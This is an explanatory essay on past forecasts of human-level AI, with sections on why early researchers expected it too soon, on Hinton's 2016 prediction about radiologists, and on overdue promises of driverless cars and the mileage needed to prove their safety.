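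AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to reach the public. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book. Even a neutral topic can have this effect. If ten people wrote books in 2000 about life in 2050, and each expected human-level AI in a different decade of the century, from 2005 to 2095, only the five who expected it before 2050 would mention it. The predictions collected from these books would have an average date of 2025, although the average belief among the ten writers was 2050.

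Collectors can worsen the bias towards early dates by recording predictions that human-level AI will arrive by a given date and leaving out predictions that it won't. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

To estimate the size of these effects, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, in which similar people answered because they were asked. In three of seven comparisons, the survey median was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts concludes, very roughly, that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do.

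The people who join a field may also be unusually hopeful about it. Someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away will probably choose another career, and so will never be asked for an expert forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that drawing forecasters from such a group can make the median forecast around two decades earlier. This is close to the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the table of groups.

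That gap may also exist because AGI researchers had thought harder about the question, or because they made their predictions a few years earlier than the others. AI Impacts did not check the second possibility. Self-selection probably explains some of the difference, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

### The founders and the 1972 survey

The cleaned collection contains six predictions made before 1980. All six had lead times below the collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

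That figure is valid only if the six are independent, but several of the early forecasters worked together and shared their optimism. The collection also leaves out the pessimists of the time. Armstrong observed in *AI timeline predictions*, an early blog post about the data, that many early sceptics said AI was impossible. Since they gave no date, they don't appear on a graph of dates. Shannon's view that smarter machines were "a long way in the future" would not have counted either. No prediction in the collection from before the 1990s had a lead time of more than fifty years.

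A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers believed. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. It asked how many years it would take to build a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level." According to Muehlhauser's breakdown, 27% of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

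Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that 63 people answered this question, about ten times as many as made the six public predictions. Their median answer was 50 years, longer than the median in almost all surveys taken between 2005 and 2015. So even in 1972, most researchers close to the field did not share Simon and Minsky's optimism.

The poll has weaknesses. Respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, with none between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. Nobody asked respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article explains little about the method, and that he may not have run the poll himself.

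Some researchers may also have had reasons to make human-level AI sound distant. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that they were disingenuous when they said it was "too early" to speculate about how their research would affect society, and that this was partly because they feared for their funding. Similar worries could have led the poll's respondents to give later dates. But researchers who need money can also promise quick results, so it's hard to say whether the need for funding made predictions later or earlier.

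When Grace wrote about the survey in 2015, almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been shown wrong. MIRI thought the respondents "did pretty well" and were more representative than the people in other surveys. Their record looks worse now, because the 50 years from 1972 ended in 2022. If human-level AI has yet to arrive, about 59% of the respondents were too early, including the median respondent.

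On the other hand, the median respondent's 50-year forecast is only about four years off so far. The survey's wording was also vague. Someone who thinks the large language models of 2023 showed "intelligence at adult human level" could say that the 50-year answer was almost exactly right, and that the 42% who expected a longer wait gave dates that were too late.

### How much early bias remains

The evidence of a bias towards early dates is strongest for public predictions made in the first decades of AI. All six predictions from before 1980 named dates before 2010, so by October 2026 each was at least 16 years too early. Censoring, the problem that later dates can't be checked yet, can't explain this because every date in the group has passed.

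AI Impacts also gives medians by group for the 18 predictions made before 2000. The median for the seven by AI researchers was 1988, at least 38 years too early. The median for the eight by futurists was 2031, which may still be right. Most of the researchers wrote much earlier than the futurists, which explains at least part of the difference. These groups are too small to show how AI researchers in general compare with futurists, but they suggest that the field's founders made most of the worst errors.

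Most of the dates predicted since 2000 are still in the future, so we can't yet check these forecasts against what happened and can only compare the forecasters with each other. The two estimates from AI Impacts are comparisons of this kind. They suggest that if the collectors had asked a wider range of people, the median might have been less than a decade later for public statements and around two decades later for groups of optimists.

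Those people could be wrong too. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, the AGI researchers' median will have been exactly right, and moving it two decades later would have made it less accurate. The corrections are most useful for estimating what the field as a whole believes. A reader who sees an AGI enthusiast publicly predict 2035 can expect a broad survey from the same time to give a date perhaps twenty years later.

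## Why did able researchers expect human-level AI so soon?

The founders of AI knew more about computers than almost anyone, yet the dates they published for human-level AI were decades too early. Ignorance alone should produce some dates that are too late, so the difficulty of predicting the future doesn't explain much. A useful explanation has to show why the dates were consistently too early, and by so much. Researchers have suggested several causes, and more than one may have contributed.

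### Generalizing from a first success

Simon and Newell already had working programs when they made their predictions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought early successes like these misled the whole field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that in every area except pattern recognition, researchers had succeeded quickly and then run into unexpected trouble.

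In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus considered this forecast totally discredited by 1965. In August 1957 the translation researcher Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates he knew of put a reliable print reader five years away. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, expected print readers to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future.

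Dreyfus blamed much of the trouble with games on the exponential growth in possible move sequences, the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill later warned about. In checkers, the rules force captures and the pieces block each other, so a program could follow some lines of play as far as twenty moves ahead. A search ten moves deep covers about 59,000 sequences if there are three choices at each move, but nearly 600 trillion if there are 30, as is typical in chess.

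Machine translation researchers made a similar mistake. They soon had programs that could look up words one at a time, and they solved many other problems in the first year. According to Bar-Hillel, this made them feel that a working system was close, when they had solved only the simplest problems. Five US government agencies went on to spend about $16 million on machine translation.

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy", the assumption that limited early success shows the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus had made the point in 1965, when he wrote that if any movement toward a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

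The trouble with this argument is that some first steps do lead to the goal. The largest simulated networks of nerve cells in 1963 had a few thousand cells. Someone who predicted from them that much larger networks would one day hold conversations would have been reasoning from a first step, and would have been right. A more informative question is how quickly the work grows as the task gets harder. If each extra move multiplies the work by 30, a small success is almost no evidence that a large one will follow. But if a method has improved steadily over many increases in computing power, there is at least some reason to expect the next increase to help.

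Dreyfus also argued, more fundamentally, that the early programs would get stuck because they couldn't notice relevant facts the way people do. A person betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. People can notice such facts when they matter without going through everything that might matter. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that considered only a fixed list would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Similarly, a chess player notices an undefended rook before working through the moves.

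Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not do this, that "the boundary is near," and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that Dreyfus had treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed. Papert particularly enjoyed Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

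Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That reading is a bit too generous, because Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition" and called for a different kind of machine, not just a different kind of program. He was right about the programs he studied but wrong about what digital computers could ever do. Large language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well. They learn from examples which details matter, so no programmer has to list them.

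Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of AI research was mostly right, but Armstrong and colleagues think researchers had little reason to listen to him then, since he was an outsider with no background in AI who contradicted the experts. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself would have agreed with the sceptics if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time.

### Misjudging which tasks are hard

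Many of AI's founders believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. This belief was natural because people find chess and advanced mathematics hard, and by the 1950s computers were doing calculations that had required highly skilled people. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody then had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence was harder for a computer than these tasks.

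By the 1980s Moravec and others had noticed that computers often did well on intelligence tests but failed at seeing and moving, which small children manage. Moravec's paradox is that abstract reasoning takes relatively little computation, while perception and movement take an enormous amount. Moravec explained that sight and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought had had very little time to evolve. People don't notice how much work their brains do when they pick up a cup.

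The paradox explains why forecasts would be too early rather than too late. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will see a computer do algebra and assume it will soon do everything people find easier.

Robots still fit the pattern quite well in 2026. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) observes that language models can solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't write down the answer with a pencil. At a 2026 competition in Beijing, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). The fastest robot a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) reports that when researchers at two leading makers of humanoid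 robots were asked whether their machines could handle any stairs or doorway, one replied, "Not reliably." Speakers at a conference covered in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) complained about robots that could do a backflip but struggled to pick up a glass of water.

Benchmarks show a similar gap. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports figures from Stanford University. The best method succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, a set of short, tidy tasks in simulation, while the best team completed 12.4% of tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers realistic household activities. Part of this gap may come from the household tasks being longer. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a twenty-step chore only about 12% of the time.

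There are other reasons not to read too much into the paradox. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* points out that robotics has had fewer researchers and less money than the rest of AI, so some of the gap may reflect less effort rather than greater difficulty. Language models could also learn from vast amounts of existing text, while no comparable record existed of physical tasks such as opening doors. The World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) reports that speakers at the 2026 Davos meeting agreed that the hardest technical work was over, though they thought home robots needed further advances. But Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a system that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment.

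Nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a random sample of tasks. People remember the cases that surprised them, such as computers that could play chess but not climb stairs, and don't mention that adding two numbers is easy for both people and computers. Several of the "easy" tasks that defeated early computers, such as reading print and holding a conversation, are now easy for machines too. Most of the forecasts define human-level AI in terms of intellectual work, all of which a machine could do without being able to climb stairs. The paradox therefore explains well why AI's founders underestimated the difficulty of language and vision, but it is a poor reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI today.

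### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four mistakes that she believed had made AI researchers overconfident. She wrote the paper a year before chatbots based on large language models became popular, and those models have weakened some of her points more than others.

The first fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that progress on narrow tasks lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Dreyfus had made the same objection to calling early successes first steps. One of her examples was GPT-3, an early large language model that some people had called a step toward general intelligence. Since then, larger models built on similar principles have written software, solved competition mathematics and passed for people in conversation. They may still fall short of human-level AI, but GPT-3 now looks much more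 like a step toward it than a dead end.

She also described the belief that tasks easy for people will be easy for machines, and gave conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk as counterexamples. Machines are now far better at conversation than at walking down a crowded sidewalk. Her fourth fallacy was that intelligence is all in the brain, when it may depend on having a body. Language models do a great deal of intellectual work without bodies, so a body is evidently less necessary than she suggested, at least for that kind of work.

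Mitchell's warning about "wishful mnemonics" has held up best. The AI researcher Drew McDermott introduced the term in the 1970s for naming part of a program after the human ability its author hopes it has. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, readers may forget to check whether it understands anything. Armstrong and colleagues find much the same mistake in the Dartmouth proposal. Its writers understood certain concepts informally, captured part of them in a formal model, and assumed they could capture the rest. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way, since a high score on a test of "reasoning" shows only that a system can do what is on the test.

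### Subproblems nobody could see

A researcher may estimate the known problem correctly and still give a date that is far too early, because other problems have yet to come to light. Suppose a machine needs solutions to five problems. For each one, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a median of 10 years, which means that the chance of a solution in the next year stays the same however long people have worked on it. The five waiting times are independent, and researchers work on all five from the start. The chance that every problem has a solution within t years is

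(1 − 2^(−t/10))⁵.

This probability reaches one half at t ≈ 29.5 years. A forecaster who sees only one of the problems will say 10 years. That is a good estimate for that problem, but the chance of solving all five by then is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Even a forecaster who sees two will say about 17.7 years.

If researchers discover each problem only after solving the one before, the median time to solve all five rises to about 67 years. The forecaster could also predict "10 years" after every success, with good reason each time, and to an outsider the field would never seem to get closer to human-level AI.

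A forecaster in the 1960s who looked only at theorem proving would have missed the problem of pattern recognition. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, suspected that successes in mechanical problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could perceive patterns. At the time, a program could use only the features that a human programmer had thought of. By late 1962 Newell was also listing problems in the organization of his own programs, and he admitted that most were still partly unsolved.

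But the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If a single discovery would solve all five problems, the median is 10 years again, and the forecaster who saw only one problem was right. Something like this happened with language models, which made rapid progress on translation, conversation and programming with much the same method. There may also be several routes to the goal. If any one of five independent ideas would be enough, and each has a median wait of 10 years, the median wait for the first is only two years. A sceptic who treats five obstacles as separate and necessary can therefore make as large an error as the optimist, in the opposite direction.

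### The planning fallacy

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the Planning Fallacy* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honors theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted. The researchers also asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it could, and the average answer, 48.6 days, was still too short.

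When students predicted out loud, they talked mostly about their plans for the task and very little about their past delays. In another experiment, the researchers told some students to connect their past experience with the current prediction, and their optimistic bias disappeared. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past record, but they overestimated how long the person would take.

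Buehler and Griffin found a similar pattern outside the university in a 1997 study with Heather MacDonald. Taxpayers who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates than other taxpayers did, but the two groups filed at about the same time. This suggests that people are more optimistic when they want the result sooner, though a follow-up by some of the same researchers is weaker support than an independent replication.

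The founders of AI were predicting the results of their own work, so we would expect them to make this mistake. But the effect in these experiments is too small to explain their forecasts. The students took 1.64 times as long as they expected. At that rate, Simon's ten-year prediction about chess would have come true in 16 years, but it took about 40. The students also knew roughly what steps remained, because many others had completed a thesis before them, whereas Simon didn't know what a world-champion chess program would look like.

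The planning fallacy predicts that people building AI will give earlier dates than people watching them. AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, but this could also be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Futurists gave dates about as early, although many of them were forecasting other people's work.

### Expertise without feedback

Psychologists who study expert judgment have found that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and badly on unique tasks without it. A weather forecaster can make hundreds of next-day forecasts a year and check each one within a day, but someone who said in 1960 that human-level AI would arrive by 1980 had to wait twenty years to learn from the result. Armstrong and Sotala went through a list of conditions that affect expert judgment and found only one that clearly favored forecasts of human-level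 AI, which is that people expect the forecasts to contain errors.

Forecasters learn from feedback only if they accept it. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues later split into 172 statements for nine volunteers to grade. Of the statements they assessed, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The researchers thought this was an impressive score for such specific predictions made ten years ahead. But assessments that Kurzweil commissioned counted far more of his predictions as correct, 102 out of 108 in one and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust his model of steady growth in computing more than his judgment.

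A lack of feedback explains why forecasts would be inaccurate, but not why they would be too early. But it probably let the early optimism last until the 1970s, when enough projects had stalled to give researchers some feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which they call "grind," from progress that needs a new insight. Video game release dates are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous, because studios know roughly what work is left. Computer chips improved at a fairly regular rate for decades because many engineers kept making small advances. By contrast, mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They know exactly what they want to prove but can't tell how long it will take to find the idea they need.

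Forecasters who rely on the growth of computing power, such as Moravec, assume that steady work is enough to reach human-level AI, often without justifying that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala think whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, is one of the few cases where the assumption is convincing, because its supporters broke the job into steps that people can check.

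The distinction between progress that needs new ideas and progress that comes from extending existing ones is a matter of degree, and it's often clear only afterwards which kind a problem needed. Researchers needed new ideas to make neural networks useful, for example, but they also got a long way by building larger ones. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is whether human-level AI still requires a new insight. If it does, forecasters should give a much wider range of dates, not just a later one, because the insight could also come next year.

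### Funding, publicity and company valuations

Researchers and companies can gain by promising results soon. The most direct evidence comes from Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory. In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Winston said that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." This can happen without anyone lying. If one laboratory promises a result in ten years and another promises it in five, a funder who can't judge the science may choose the second. The first laboratory then has a reason to promise it in four, and researchers who refuse to join in may have to leave the field.

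Investors create a similar pressure. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion once its machine works, and investors discount future money at 20% a year. If they expect the machine in ten years, the company is worth about $16 billion today. If they expect it in five, the company is worth about $40 billion, two and a half times as much. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists that useful humanoid robots were less than five years away, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. Nvidia sells chips for robots, so he had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, though he may also believe the forecast and may turn out to be right.

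Claims can also become exaggerated when no money is involved. Dreyfus traced the claims made about a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote in 1958 that it wasn't fully debugged but was "good in the opening." In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. At the same meeting, the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game." The program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus accused its creators of keeping quiet about its failures, while Papert considered his charges against Simon defamatory.

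Still, incentives don't explain the timing of the early forecasts very well. If scarce funding made researchers promise human-level AI sooner, there should be many such promises from the 1970s, after governments cut their support, but Muehlhauser found very few. Most of the boldest dates come from the late 1950s and the 1960s, before those cuts, when researchers had recent successes to point to. Also, Winston was talking about exaggeration in general, which could mean overstating what a program could already do, and he didn't mention dates.

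Grant-seeking is a particularly poor explanation for Simon's predictions. He was still defending them in 1998, long after they could have won him a grant. He seems to have meant them. The early successes and the problems he couldn't yet see do much more to explain why.

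## Why were the forecasts about radiologists and driverless cars wrong?

Predictions in 2016 that radiologists would soon be unnecessary and that driverless cars would soon be everywhere were too early. The forecasters had seen machines do the central task well, but they underestimated both the rest of the job and the work of making a machine reliable enough to do the task alone. Neural networks could already find some diseases in medical images, and Google's test cars had driven over a million miles with a person ready to take over. This was much more evidence than Simon had when he predicted a computer chess champion, because no program could play a complete game at the time.

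### Hinton's forecast

Radiologists are doctors who specialize in medical images such as X-rays and MRI scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a longer, slightly paraphrased version of his remarks, in which he added that it might take ten years.

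Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do, but his advice was about jobs. A US medical student who started in 2016 would finish specialist training in about 2025 and might then work for thirty years. The advice was sound only if hospitals would need far fewer radiologists for most of that time.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim to have meant only image analysis is a little generous to himself, because in 2016 he also compared the profession to a cartoon coyote running off a cliff, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. That sounds like a remark about people's careers.

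The number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to figures cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The average salary for US radiologists had reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The high pay suggests that hospitals still wanted the extra radiologists.

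AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. That is a fair judgment of the advice, but we can't tell from the number of radiologists whether software reads scans better than they do.

### How well AI reads scans

Hinton guessed in 2026 that US regulators had approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. The Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices already had over 700 entries for radiology in 2024, though many of those devices sharpen images or sort scans by urgency.

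Some of the best trial evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI procedure, software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. This procedure needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without significantly more false alarms.

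This is a large gain, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial also covered only one type of image, taken for one purpose. A chest scan may show pneumonia, a tumor and a broken rib, and the radiologist has to report all of them. A program that detects only one of these does a small part of the reading, however good it is.

Programs can also do worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training images. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it did worse at other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The network could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so identifying the hospital improved the network's score even though it gave no information about a patient's lungs.

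Even a program that is better on average may need supervision. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that AI will still make some mistakes that people would not. Suppose a radiologist misses 50 of 1,000 tumors and a program misses 30, but 10 of those 30 are large tumors that any radiologist would see. A hospital would then have good reason to keep a radiologist looking at every scan, so it would find more tumors but might not save much time.

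Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep the radiologist. When a doctor signs the report, it is fairly clear who is responsible for a missed tumor. If software writes the report alone, the hospital and the software's maker have to settle which of them pays, and a single fault could affect thousands of patients before anyone notices. Regulators have also approved most of these tools to assist a doctor, so a maker would usually need a new approval to sell one for use without a doctor.

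### Why Hinton thinks he was early

In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview with the podcast Big Technology, Hinton said his forecast was "way early, because I didn't understand enough." Among other things, he had missed that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read each scan faster and more cheaply, so hospitals do more scans.

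Lower prices alone probably can't explain why radiologists' employment held up. Suppose a scan costs $300, of which $100 pays for the reading, and AI lets radiologists read twice as fast. The reading then costs $50, so the price of the scan falls to $250, a drop of about 17%. To keep the same number of radiologists busy, the number of scans would have to double, which would be an unusually strong response to a 17% discount.

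Hinton's account is more plausible if radiologists were already in short supply, as they were according to a 2025 paper cited by AI Forecast Ledger. If patients are waiting because nobody has time to read their scans, faster reading lets hospitals do more scans even at the old price. But the employment figures also fit another explanation, that AI had not yet made most radiologists much faster, so there were few lost jobs for extra demand to replace.

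Hinton also admitted that he hadn't known much about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the work on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Many radiologists also discuss treatment with patients, advise other doctors on which scan to order, or guide a needle during a biopsy. Hinton had mistaken a task for a job. A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, while a job combines many tasks with responsibility for the outcome.

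Radiologists do more than read scans, but this protects fewer jobs than people sometimes assume. If reading scans takes 60% of radiologists' time and software does all of it, a hospital with ten radiologists has enough work left for four. The other tasks would keep the profession from disappearing, but they don't explain why it grew.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists. He thinks even the scan reading is happening much more slowly than he predicted, so his error was partly about capability too.

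### Promises of driverless cars

Engineers grade automated driving by level. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but a person must watch it constantly. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, Level 5 cars still did not exist in July 2026.

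The table lists some of the best-known promises from carmakers and technology companies.

| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Date named (lead time) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 (5 years) | Google's sister company Waymo opened a Level 4 service in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models | 2020 (7 years) | Not met; in 2026 the systems widely on sale were Level 2 |
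| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of ride-hailing cars without steering wheels | 2021 (5 years) | Not met; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 (5 years) | Not met |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 (1 year) | Not done by the deadline |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 (1 year) | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |

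Brin was about three years too early if a service in one metropolitan area counts. The forecasts of wide use were much further off. In November 2026 Waymo, the largest US operator, had around 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). That is 0.4% of the million Musk expected in 2020. In the same month Lyft's finance chief said robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.

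The service is growing fast from this small base. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). It reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). This is one more promise with a deadline from a car company, though Waymo already has thousands of cars in service.

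Better driving software wouldn't remove every obstacle to growth. Lyft's finance chief also mentioned hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo still couldn't serve the city's main airport, that some San Diego officials wanted more authority over where its taxis could go, and that its cars were taking up spaces at public charging stations.

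### Why rare cases take longest

A car that drives 99.99% of miles without a serious mistake would still make one every 10,000 miles, which is less than many Americans drive in a year. A 20-mile demonstration would almost certainly go well, because the chance of seeing a mistake would be about 1 in 500.

Engineers can fix common problems quickly because they see them often. Suppose they need ten examples of a situation to train and test the software. If the situation comes up once every million miles, they need about ten million miles of driving, which would take Waymo less than three weeks at its early 2026 pace of over four million miles a week. If it comes up once every 100 million miles, they need about a billion miles, which would take nearly five years at the same pace. Google's cars had covered only 1.3 million miles by 2015, so its engineers had probably not yet seen many of the situations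 they would eventually have to handle.

There are also many kinds of rare situation. If there are 1,000 kinds and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles, it will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. Engineers can simulate the situations they think of, and software that learns general rules may handle some that are new to it. But progress will look slower towards the end, because each remaining problem takes longer to find.

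### The cost of proving reliability

Proving that a car is safe is slow for a similar reason. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a death rate of F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

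(1 − F)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than people, its maker needs a distance so long that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death. That distance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. By the same method, one death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

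Measuring the death rate is harder still. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so showing that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers takes only about four million miles without an injury.

These calculations also assume that the cars and their surroundings don't change, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But companies often update their software and move into new cities. Strictly speaking, after a major update, some of the old miles no longer count as evidence.

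Nobody could show in 2020 that driverless cars killed fewer people than human drivers did, because proving it would have taken too many miles of driving. This explains less of the delay in launching the cars, since US regulators didn't demand such proof. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix with far fewer than the 275 million miles the proof would have required. It relied instead on a safety case, a structured argument that combines road tests with other evidence.

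### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. This is very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock's death rate also covers all US roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow.

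The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58).

An independent study gives results similar to Waymo's own figures, which deserve some suspicion because the company is reporting on its own product. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes.

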